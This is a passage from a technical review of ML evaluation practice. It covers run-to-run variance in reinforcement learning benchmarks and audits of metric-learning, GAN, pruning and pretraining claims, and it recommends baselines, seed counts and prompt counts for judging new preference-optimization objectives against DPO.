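Most papers on this benchmark used three to five runs per game, but reliable comparisons of median scores needed about 50 to 100. Even with 100 runs, two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by 20 percent. The median over games is also biased when each game's score comes from only a few runs. For the SPR algorithm, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 36 percent of SPR's average improvement over a rival.

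More runs can't correct a comparison that scores algorithms in different ways. CURL, one of the newer algorithms, appeared to beat van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow. But its developers had used a procedure similar to reporting the highest score reached during training, instead of the usual final score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated that Rainbow by CURL's procedure, it scored far above CURL's published result. The same bias can affect preference optimization when researchers select the best checkpoint for one method but not for another.

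Since 100 runs are too expensive for most teams, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all runs. It is less sensitive than the ordinary mean to a few extreme games and needs fewer runs than the median.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" used confidence intervals to recheck published claims on three benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals of several methods overlapped with those of the methods they were supposed to beat. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they claimed to improve on.

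On Procgen, a set of 16 game-like tasks, many methods reported as improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance, averaged over tasks, of beating the older method when one run of each was compared. This is different from the chance that the new method is better. If scores follow a normal distribution, a method that is better by three quarters of a standard deviation wins only about 70 percent of these comparisons. A figure of 70 percent can therefore reflect a real improvement, while one near 50 percent means there is little or none.

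The paper changed how researchers report results. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) describe the interquartile mean with a bootstrapped confidence interval as one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty. They add that it measures how precisely a team knows the average, not how much individual runs differ. Someone who can do only one run needs to know how much runs differ.

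### Which lessons carry over to preference optimization?

The large numbers of runs recommended for Atari don't apply directly to fine-tuning, because training from scratch by trial and error is much noisier. Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of 100 runs as a share of the possible score range. The gap was at most 5 percent for image classifiers, but on 21 robot-control tasks it averaged 29 percent for PPO and 20 percent for SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm. On one task, about 30 percent of PPO runs failed completely.

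DPO is closer to the classifiers because it starts from a capable model and learns from fixed data. In Li's experiments, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, which implies a gap of about 7.6 points between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five runs, and the bug in Li's data ordering makes it less certain.

But the gains that preference optimization papers claim are also smaller. With as much noise as in Li's experiments, detecting a 2-point gain with 80 percent power would take a little over 20 runs per method.

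The statistical tools also need changes. Agarwal and colleagues compute confidence intervals by resampling training runs and treating the set of games as fixed. A win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on which 805 prompts it uses and how the judge model rates the answers. Running more seeds doesn't reduce either source of error, so an interval based only on seeds would be too narrow for claims about other prompts.

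The lesson about code applies fully to preference optimization, where implementations also differ, as the three TRPO codebases did. SimPO's default $\beta$, for example, differs by a factor of 20 between libraries. Engstrom and colleagues' method of moving details from one algorithm to another works just as well for a loss and a training schedule. Meng and colleagues did something similar when they added SimPO's length normalization to DPO.

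The implementation details that matter in one setting may not matter in another. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages within each batch made little difference for simulated robots. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, advantage normalization more than doubled PPO's score on introductory programming problems.

The Rainbow comparison is a good model for testing methods that add epochs or rounds, because it gave the baseline extra training too. But extra training may not help DPO as much as it helped Rainbow. As an Atari agent improves, it collects more useful data for its next updates. Offline DPO trains on the same pairs however much the model improves, and a second epoch often did little or made the model worse. Iterative DPO is more like Rainbow because it trains on new answers from the improved model. A fair baseline for a new iterative method needs the same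 number of updates and new answers from its own model in every round.

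## What did audits of computer vision and language-model pretraining find?

Researchers in computer vision and language-model pretraining have also retested methods that reported gains over older ones. When the older method got an equally good schedule, training recipe or search, usually a third or less of the newer method's lead remained, and sometimes the older method did better. Some leads held up, including those of one family of image-search losses, a loss for generating pictures of faces, and a method for heavily compressing networks. Averaging these results into one survival rate makes little sense because some studies measure accuracy and others training speed, and because researchers tend to audit fields whose claims already look doubtful.

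### Thirteen losses for image search

Metric learning is the closest parallel to preference optimization, because many of its papers propose a new loss for learning from comparisons. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves embeddings of images from the same class closer together and embeddings of images from different classes further apart, so that a search engine can find similar images by distance.

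The usual baselines are two losses from 2006. The contrastive loss works on pairs of images. If $d_p$ is the distance between two images of the same class and $d_n$ the distance between two images of different classes, the loss is

$$[d_p - m_{\text{pos}}]_+ + [m_{\text{neg}} - d_n]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Training stops pushing once the first distance is below $m_{\text{pos}}$ and the second is above $m_{\text{neg}}$. The triplet loss compares two distances from the same image:

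$$[d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+$$

Here the distance $d_{ap}$ to an image of the same class must be smaller than the distance $d_{an}$ to an image of another class by a margin of at least $m$. SimPO's $\gamma$ is a similar margin between the scores of two answers.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, looked at how later papers had compared their losses with these two and found several kinds of unequal treatment:

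- **Different networks.** A widely cited paper from 2017 used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already finds the right class 8 to 10 points more often on the standard datasets.
- **Unreported details.** The code for a paper from 2019 freezes part of the network during training. A comment in the code credits this with a gain of 2 points on one dataset, but the paper doesn't mention it.
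- **Tuning on the test set.** Most papers had no validation set. They checked test accuracy throughout training and reported the highest value.
- **Copied baselines.** Many of the low scores for the old losses seem to come from one paper from 2016. Its code used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, which for 32 images would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Later papers kept citing the results instead of running the baselines again.

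For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus one combined with a method for picking informative pairs, using the same pretrained network, batch size and image processing. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting. They split the training classes into four parts and scored each setting by training on three parts and validating on the fourth, holding out each part in turn. They then trained with the best setting ten times and tested the results on classes not used in the search.

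The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, for nine of the losses:

| Loss | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
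| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

The contrastive loss scored highest on birds, 13 years after its introduction. Many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100 percent over it, but the largest in the retest was 4.6 percent, for CosFace on cars. Excluding FastAP, which did unusually badly with small batches, the newer losses averaged 2.0 points below the contrastive loss on birds and 1.4 points above it on both cars and products.

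Musgrave and colleagues call the real progress "marginal at best", which is a little harsh. CosFace's lead of 3.7 points on cars and ArcFace's lead of 3.1 on products are far outside the confidence intervals. The relative lead on cars also looks larger on a stricter measure that rewards finding all the images of a class, not just one. On that measure, the multi-similarity loss scored 28.1 percent and the contrastive loss 24.9, a gain of 13 percent.

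Most of the surviving gains came from ProxyNCA, normalized softmax, CosFace, ArcFace and SoftTriple, which compare each image with learned class vectors instead of other images. All five beat the contrastive loss on cars, and they took the top five places on products, scoring within half a point of each other. As with pairwise and pointwise preference objectives, the type of loss mattered more than the particular version. However, part of the difference could come from sampling, because the class-vector losses trained on batches with one image from each of 32 classes, while the others used four images from each of eight.

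The results also suggest that the advantage of pairwise preference objectives doesn't extend to every kind of comparison. The triplet loss depends only on the difference between two distances, like a pairwise objective, while the contrastive loss has a separate term for each distance, like a pointwise one. Yet the contrastive loss beat the triplet loss on all three datasets, though only narrowly on the products dataset.

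Musgrave and colleagues searched over the settings specific to each loss but trained the network at a fixed learning rate of $10^{-6}$. A loss that works best at another rate would have been at a disadvantage, and more rounds of the same search wouldn't have corrected this.

### GAN losses with a hundred trials each

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Many papers proposed new losses for training GANs. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven of these losses using nearly the same network architecture. For each loss and dataset, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings from wide ranges, then reran the best setting with 50 seeds.

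They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better.

| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein (WGAN) | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
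| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

The original GAN paper introduced the minimax and non-saturating losses. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any later loss consistently outperforms the non-saturating one. They suggest that improvements can come more from computing budget and tuning than from the algorithm.

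Tuning certainly had a large effect. With its recommended settings, WGAN scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA, compared with 55.2 and 41.3 after the search. Those improvements of 99 and 57 points are larger than the differences between the best and worst tuned losses on the same datasets, which are 32 and 36 points. (The recommended settings came from work with other architectures, so they were not a fair estimate of WGAN's performance either.)

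But the first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table. WGAN has a lower average FID than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets. The two are nearly tied on MNIST, but the 5-point gap on Fashion-MNIST is about 15 times its standard error. On faces, WGAN with a gradient penalty scored 30.0 and the non-saturating loss scored 55.0, after equal tuning. The gradient-penalty version came last on MNIST, so its advantage depends on the data.

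The case for the non-saturating loss is stronger when the hyperparameter search is small. In a second experiment, Lucic and colleagues chose narrow ranges based on the Fashion-MNIST results and tried 50 settings within them on each dataset. The ranges worked well on the other datasets for the non-saturating loss but less well for WGAN. A team that can't search widely on its own data might therefore prefer the non-saturating loss, even if WGAN can reach better scores.

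Lucic and colleagues also plotted the expected best score for each number of tuning trials, as Dodge and colleagues later did for text classifiers. A weaker loss could beat a stronger one if it was given more trials. Li cites the GAN audit to support comparing losses at fixed settings, but the audit's results suggest that such comparisons can be misleading.

### Replaying the learning rate after pruning

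Network pruning offers the clearest evidence about schedules. Pruning removes the least useful weights from a trained network to make it smaller. This usually lowers accuracy, so researchers retrain the remaining weights for more epochs. For years, most researchers retrained at a small, constant learning rate, usually the final rate from the original training.

Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, tested two alternatives to fine-tuning. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training and repeats the rest of the schedule. It came from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that small subnetworks emerge early in training that can reach full accuracy on their own. Learning rate rewinding keeps the trained weights and repeats only that part of the schedule.

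Consider an image classifier whose original training lasted 160 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped to 0.01 after epoch 80 and to 0.001 after epoch 120. These are the options for 72 epochs of retraining:

| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From the end of training | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | From epoch 88 | 0.01 for 32 epochs, then 0.001 |
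| Learning rate rewinding | From the end of training | 0.01 for 32 epochs, then 0.001 |
| Cyclic restart | From the end of training | Warmup to 0.1, then cosine decay |

The first and third rows differ only in schedule, and the second and third differ only in starting weights. Across image classifiers and a translation model, Renda and colleagues found that weight rewinding generally beat fine-tuning with the same number of retraining epochs, and that learning rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding. The benefit therefore came from the schedule, and returning to early weights was unnecessary.

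The fourth row comes from *Network Pruning That Matters* (Le and Hua, 2021). To test whether repeating the original schedule was important, Le and Hua tried two schedules that return to the highest learning rate of the original training. Both generally did about as well as rewinding, and the cyclic restart was often slightly better. They concluded that rewinding works because it uses a larger learning rate. In the example, the learning rates over the 72 epochs sum to 0.072 for fine-tuning, 0.36 for rewinding and roughly 3.6 for the cyclic restart.

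A later experiment by Zimmer, Spiegel and Pokutta (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining*, shows how much accuracy is at stake. They pruned a ResNet-50 classifier once and retrained it with different schedules:

| Schedule | 70% of weights removed, 2 epochs (%) | 90% removed, 10 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 73.5 | 64.6 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 73.5 | 64.6 |
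| Restart, original schedule compressed | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| Cyclic restart | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| Adaptive restart | 73.7 | 72.0 |

Rewinding has no advantage here because a rewind this short repeats only the end of the schedule, when the learning rate was already at its lowest. This supports Le and Hua's explanation. A restart adds 6 to 7 points when 90 percent of the weights are pruned, but an ordinary restart does more harm than good when 70 percent are pruned and the network has only two epochs to recover. Zimmer and colleagues' adaptive version sets the peak learning rate according to how much pruning changed the weights and how long retraining will last.

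Restarts between rounds of preference training may likewise help or hurt depending on how far the model still has to move.

### Do better pruning methods survive a better schedule?

Many papers had proposed sophisticated ways of choosing what to remove, but they retrained with different schedules and credited the gains to the choice. Le and Hua took one of the simplest methods, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, and retrained with a cyclic restart. Starting from a ResNet-50 with 76.15 percent accuracy on ImageNet, they compared their results with published ones at similar network sizes:

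| Published method | Parameters removed | Published accuracy (%) | Simple pruning with restart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 17% | 71.95 | 75.26 |
| GAL | 43% | 69.88 | 73.81 |
| HRankPlus | 41% | 75.56 | 75.59 |
| HRankPlus | 57% | 74.19 | 74.39 |

Le and Hua also removed filters at random. With a restart, random pruning beat the published accuracy of Taylor pruning in two of three cases, by 74.91 to 74.50 percent and by 75.54 to 75.48 percent. In the third case, which removed only 11 percent of the parameters, Taylor pruning led by 76.43 to 75.93 percent. Le and Hua ran most of their ImageNet experiments only once, so the smallest of these gaps don't show that either method is better.

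The choice of filters still matters. When Le and Hua retrained both kinds of network identically, random pruning was less accurate than removing the smallest filters. The random networks did better when they also had the better schedule, so a better schedule can outweigh a bad pruning rule.

An audit can also undertrain one of the methods it compares. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) reported that training a small network from scratch matches or beats pruning a large one and fine-tuning it, at least when pruning removes whole filters. Le and Hua repeated that comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-34. The fine-tuned network reached 72.96 percent accuracy, and the one trained from scratch with the same computing budget reached 73.03 percent. Retraining the pruned network with a learning-rate restart raised its accuracy to 73.44 percent, so part of the case against pruning had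 depended on a poor retraining schedule.

Zimmer and colleagues ran the most even contest. Other researchers had developed methods that prune gradually during training, partly to avoid retraining. Zimmer and colleagues gave these methods and simple pruning with retraining the same total of 90 epochs on ImageNet, and tuned each with its own grid. These are five of the methods:

| Method | 70% removed (%) | 80% removed (%) | 90% removed (%) |
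|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning, adaptive restart | 75.6 | 75.1 | 73.5 |
| DPF | 75.6 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| DNW | 75.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| GMP | 74.6 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| STR | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.1 |

Simple pruning beat most of its successors, but DPF and DNW stayed ahead when more weights were removed. DNW processes images at little more than a third of simple pruning's speed. DPF is as fast as simple pruning and still leads by half a point with 90 percent of weights removed, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.05. It lets removed weights return if they prove useful later in training, which may matter most when few weights remain. STR may be better than it scored here, because Zimmer and colleagues couldn't reproduce the higher accuracy its inventors had reported.

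### An old network with a modern recipe

Papers on new image classifiers often compare them with ResNet-50, a network from 2015, using the accuracy it reached with the training methods of that time. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the network unchanged and searched for a better way to train it. They trained it for longer and used stronger image distortions, a different optimizer and a different loss. A widely used version of ResNet-50 had 76.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and theirs reached 80.4 percent with 600 epochs of training. Their 100-epoch recipe reached 78.1 percent, so extra epochs explain only part of the gain.

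They also trained newer networks with the 600-epoch recipe. Subtracting ResNet-50's accuracy before and after gives the leads in percentage points:

| Network | Lead with original recipes | Lead with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| ViT-S | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| RegNetY-4GF | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

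RegNetY-4GF kept a third of its lead, and most of the others kept less than a fifth, but ResNet-101, a deeper version of the baseline design, kept more than four fifths. Making the network larger reliably improved results, while much of the apparent benefit of new designs came from the training recipes introduced with them.

These numbers underestimate the newer networks somewhat, because Wightman and colleagues had tuned the recipe for ResNet-50. To see how much this matters, they developed one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size (the ViT-S in the table):

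| ImageNet accuracy | ResNet-50 (%) | DeiT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50's recipe | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| DeiT-S's recipe | 79.2 | 80.4 |

Each network wins when both are trained with its recipe, so a team could reach either conclusion while training them identically. Li's comparison has the same weakness, since it used one $\beta$ for objectives that need very different values. When each network is trained with its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points, and by 1.3 points on a second test set of newly collected images.

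The random seed had a small effect on scores. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best seed scored 0.26 points above the average, but a different seed was best on a second test set, so the lead on the first was mostly luck.

### Faster pretraining, or an unfinished baseline?

A subtler schedule problem can make methods for speeding up pretraining look better than they are. Suppose a standard run and a new method each take 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero. The new method has faster steps and finishes in 20 hours, while the standard run needs 24. The new method is ahead at 20 hours, but the standard run's learning rate is still at 17 percent of its peak, and models usually improve as the rate falls to zero. A standard run planned for 20 hours might have done just as well. Kaddour,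 Key and colleagues (2023) found this kind of comparison in several of the papers they examined in *No Train No Gain*.

They set fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a reference machine and made every method's learning rate finish decaying exactly when the budget ran out. They tuned each method by its pretraining loss, trained two kinds of language model (BERT and T5), and ran three seeds. The methods fell into three groups:

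- Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips some layers at random.
- Selective backprop and RHO loss try to train only on the most informative examples.
- Lion and Sophia are optimizers meant to replace Adam.

After pretraining, they fine-tuned the T5 models to follow written instructions and scored how closely the answers matched reference answers:

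| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |

Layer stacking led by 4.7 points after 6 hours and 0.9 after 12, but was 0.6 behind after 24. It was also the only method that consistently reached a lower training loss than the baseline, although that lead almost disappeared at 24 hours. On BERT, neither method of selecting examples beat standard training on validation loss with any of the three datasets.

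Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no method improved performance on later tasks with a 24-hour budget. That is a fair reading, but three seeds leave some room for doubt. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, standard training scored 78.3 after 24 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and layer stacking scored 79.4. The results for Lion and Sophia need more caution. In one BERT set-up, Lion's GLUE score had a standard deviation of 13.7 points, which suggests unstable training. Even 24 hours on a single processor is very short for pretraining, so these results may not apply to large runs.

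Later work found more lasting gains from new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares ten optimizers, including baselines, with careful tuning for each, on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. After tuning, the fastest, such as Muon and Soap, were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest, where between a tenth and a quarter of the claimed speed-up remained. The ranking of two optimizers could also flip late in training as the learning rate decayed, so a comparison partway through could be misleading.

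## What baselines and ablations should a new method have to report?

A paper proposing a new preference objective should show that it beats DPO when both get equal tuning and training, and that nothing else the team changed explains the gain. Recent papers report some of the necessary controls but rarely all of them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a minimal version of these controls takes roughly 760 GPU-hours, but it can reliably detect only gains of about three points or more.

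| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| DPO and length-normalized DPO, each with as many trials as the new method | Crediting the objective with the benefit of a larger search |
| A wider grid whenever the best value lies on its edge | Missing a method's best settings |
| DPO with the same total steps and tokens | Mistaking extra training for a better objective |
| SFT continued on the preferred answers | Crediting comparisons with what good examples teach |
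| The old objective with the new schedule, and the reverse | Crediting the objective with the schedule's effect |
| Several seeds, with proof that the seed changes the run | Mistaking luck for progress |
| Settings chosen on prompts outside the test set | Fitting the settings to the test |
| Best score against number of trials | Hiding how much search the gain requires |
| Answer length and distance from the reference model | Mistaking longer answers or a bigger change for better training |

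### Baselines

The size of a reported gain can depend heavily on the baseline's settings. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a modified DPO, gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at five starting values of $\beta$:

| Starting $\beta$ | DPO (%) | New method (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 7.0 |
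| 0.8 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 8.6 |

The team used $\beta = 0.01$ in its main experiments, the value at which the new method's lead over DPO is smallest. At the common default of 0.1, the lead would have been three times as large. But both methods did best at the lowest value tried, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best $\beta$ can be as low as 0.003. The grid should therefore extend to lower values for both methods, until scores fall on either side of the best one. The new method also loses less than DPO when $\beta$ is too high, which is a separate advantage worth reporting.

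In an equal search, each method gets the same number of complete configurations, chosen by the same measure. If the new method has an extra hyperparameter, random search can keep the number of trials equal. Copying settings from earlier papers isn't enough. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tuned on a development set but acknowledge that they didn't exhaustively retune their baselines. One baseline was β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ during training. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it won only 9 percent of comparisons with DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. In *LSC-DPO*, β-DPO came within 3 points of DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. The poor result on the 8-billion-parameter model is more likely due to unsuitable settings than to β-DPO being useless.

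Length-normalized DPO should be a baseline because many new objectives also divide by length. Without it, a paper can credit a more elaborate idea with a gain that comes from dividing by length. Developers also use it, and *Olmo 3* (2025) trained three models with it, tuning the learning rate and the amount of data while keeping $\beta$ at 5. For 200-token answers, a $\beta$ of 5 multiplies the total log-ratios by $5/200 = 0.025$, which is a normal $\beta$ for standard DPO, so length-normalized DPO needs its own range of $\beta$.

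A comparison that equalizes training should count any preliminary runs. Khorasani and colleagues' method first trains five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, to estimate how uncertain the preferences are. If each model makes one pass over its share, together they process the equivalent of four passes over the full training data before the final run starts. The team matched the number of updates in the final runs and disclosed that total compute differs. A fairer test would let DPO use the extra compute for longer training or more trials. Since extra epochs can hurt DPO, the team should tune the longer run separately and report the better result from the two training lengths.

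Continued SFT tests whether the rejected answers contribute anything. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) builds its SFT set from the preferred answers in the same pairs that DPO later uses. To turn this into a baseline, a team would continue SFT on those answers from DPO's starting model, for the same number of steps as DPO. If the resulting model scores as well as the DPO model, it may have needed only good examples. DPO processes both answers in each pair, so SFT with equal steps processes only about half as many tokens. A second SFT run with equal tokens would show whether that difference matters.

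SFT also needs its own learning rate, because running it at DPO's rate could make it look useless. Mahadik and colleagues used $3\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, several times the highest rate they tried for DPO.

### Separating the objective from the schedule

Suppose a team proposes a new objective together with a new schedule that restarts the learning rate halfway through. It should train all four combinations for the same number of steps. These win rates are invented:

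| Invented win rates (%) | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20 | 23 |
| New objective | 21 | 26 |

A paper that compares only the full method with ordinary DPO would report a gain of 6 points. The new objective adds 1 point with the old schedule and 3 with the new one (reading down the columns), for an average of 2. The new schedule adds 3 points with DPO and 5 with the new objective (reading across the rows), for an average of 4. On average, then, two thirds of the 6-point gain comes from the schedule, which anyone can use with DPO.

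The objective adds 3 points with the new schedule and 1 point with the old one. The interaction is the difference between these effects, $3 - 1 = 2$ points. Without it, the full method would have scored 24 percent. Those 2 extra points can't be attributed to the objective or the schedule alone, and the averages split them equally between the two.

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.7 points, the objective's average effect also has a standard error of 0.7, but the interaction's is 1.4. An estimate of 2 points would then be strong evidence of an average effect but weak evidence of an interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many runs.

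Each combination of objective and schedule needs its own hyperparameter search, as in the factorial design for iterative DPO. Tuning only the full method would probably exaggerate the effects of both the objective and the schedule.

Some methods build a schedule into the objective. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the balance between raising preferred answers and lowering rejected ones as training progresses. The two-by-two table can't separate the objective from the schedule here because the schedule is part of the objective. Instead, a team could hold the strengths constant at their training averages, after tuning, and see whether the gain remains. It could also run the changes in reverse order. If either version does as well, the timing isn't the reason for the gain.

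### How many judged prompts does a 2-point gain need?

Chance affects a comparison of two win rates in three ways. The benchmark contains only a sample of possible prompts, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls data noise. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which is prediction noise. Finally, another training run would produce a somewhat different model.

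Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts $n$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent threshold, it becomes

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the data noise in the difference between the two models, $\sigma^2$ is their combined prediction noise, and $K$ is the number of answers each model writes per prompt. The formula assumes a paired analysis, which subtracts the two models' scores on each prompt before averaging. Pairing removes much of the noise because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

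Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, with one answer per question, the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score. At a win rate of 25 percent, that is 0.1875. On a mathematics benchmark, the standard error from data noise was less than half of that from prediction noise, so data noise made up at most a fifth of the variance. The table assumes that both findings also hold for chat prompts, where a fifth is only a guess:

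| Analysis | Prompts needed for a 2-point gain | Smallest gain that 805 prompts can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per prompt | 7,360 | 6.0 points |
| Paired, one answer | 3,680 | 4.3 points |
| Paired, four answers | 1,470 | 2.7 points |
| Paired, ten answers | 1,030 | 2.3 points |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so even ten answers per prompt wouldn't quite be enough. Readers who have only two published averages can only do the unpaired analysis, so teams have good reason to release the scores for each prompt.

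Miller shows that making the model always choose its most probable answer doesn't solve the problem of noise, because it can turn prediction noise, which averaging reduces, into data noise, which averaging doesn't reduce. The judge also adds noise. *SGDPO* (2025) had GPT judge identical answers repeatedly and found that its verdicts varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench.

Treating several answers to one prompt as independent observations makes the error bars too narrow. Miller found that on one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, accounting for that grouping tripled the standard error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles such grouping, estimates how many prompts a comparison needs, and corrects for the number of methods tested.

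### How many seeds does it need?

The table above treats the two trained models as fixed. A claim about training methods also has to cover the variation between runs. If each method has $m$ seeds and every trained model answers each prompt once, the squared standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2s^2}{m} + \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/m}{n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between training runs. More seeds reduce the run-to-run variation and the prediction noise, but only more prompts reduce the data noise. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80 percent power requires a standard error of about 0.7 points. These combinations achieve it at a win rate of 25 percent:

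| Standard deviation between runs | Seeds per method | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 | 1,650 |
| 1.0 points | 10 | 1,700 |
| 2.3 points | 40 | 1,700 |

The last row uses the standard deviation of DPO's scores in Li's experiments. With a standard deviation of 1 point, five seeds and AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts can detect a gain of about 3.1 points. (The formula is slightly optimistic for very small numbers of seeds, because the team also has to estimate the standard deviation.)

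Papers often measure evaluation noise but not variation between training runs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports means and confidence intervals over five seeds, but those seeds control how the trained models sample their answers. The intervals don't show how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the standard errors that the AlpacaEval software calculates. For a DPO model with a raw win rate of 16.8 percent, the standard error is 1.32 points, exactly what 805 independent prompts would give, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. The new method has a win rate of 36.7 percent and a reported standard error of 0.92 points. That is about half what the same calculation gives, so the reported figure may be a mistake.

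*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to the standard. It reports results from three training seeds, which changed the data order, pair sampling and some initial weights. Scores varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs, while the new method led ordinary DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points. Variation between seeds can't plausibly explain a lead that large, but unequal tuning could.

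Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison more precise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which uses DPO to train models to describe internal activations in words, subtracts the SFT score from the DPO score within each of five seeds. DPO's gain on one measure was 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across seeds. A paper on a new objective could do the same with DPO as the baseline, giving both methods the same data order for each seed.

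Teams should also check that their seeds work, since Li's seeds had no effect on most of the early runs. Two runs with different seeds should process the data in a different order and end with different weights.

### Selecting and describing the winner

Choosing settings on the test prompts favours whichever method had more trials. To avoid this, Khorasani and colleagues tuned on 500 prompts, compared variants on another 400, and confirmed the results on 800 new ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, their best method's win rate against DPO was 68.0 percent on the 400 prompts and 65.3 percent on the 800. SimPO's fell by almost as much, from 61.0 to 58.9 percent, so most of the drop probably comes from the change of prompts rather than from selection. On a smaller model, two of the new variants swapped ranks between the two sets. The team trained every model with a single seed, so the confidence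 intervals reflect only variation from the choice of prompts.

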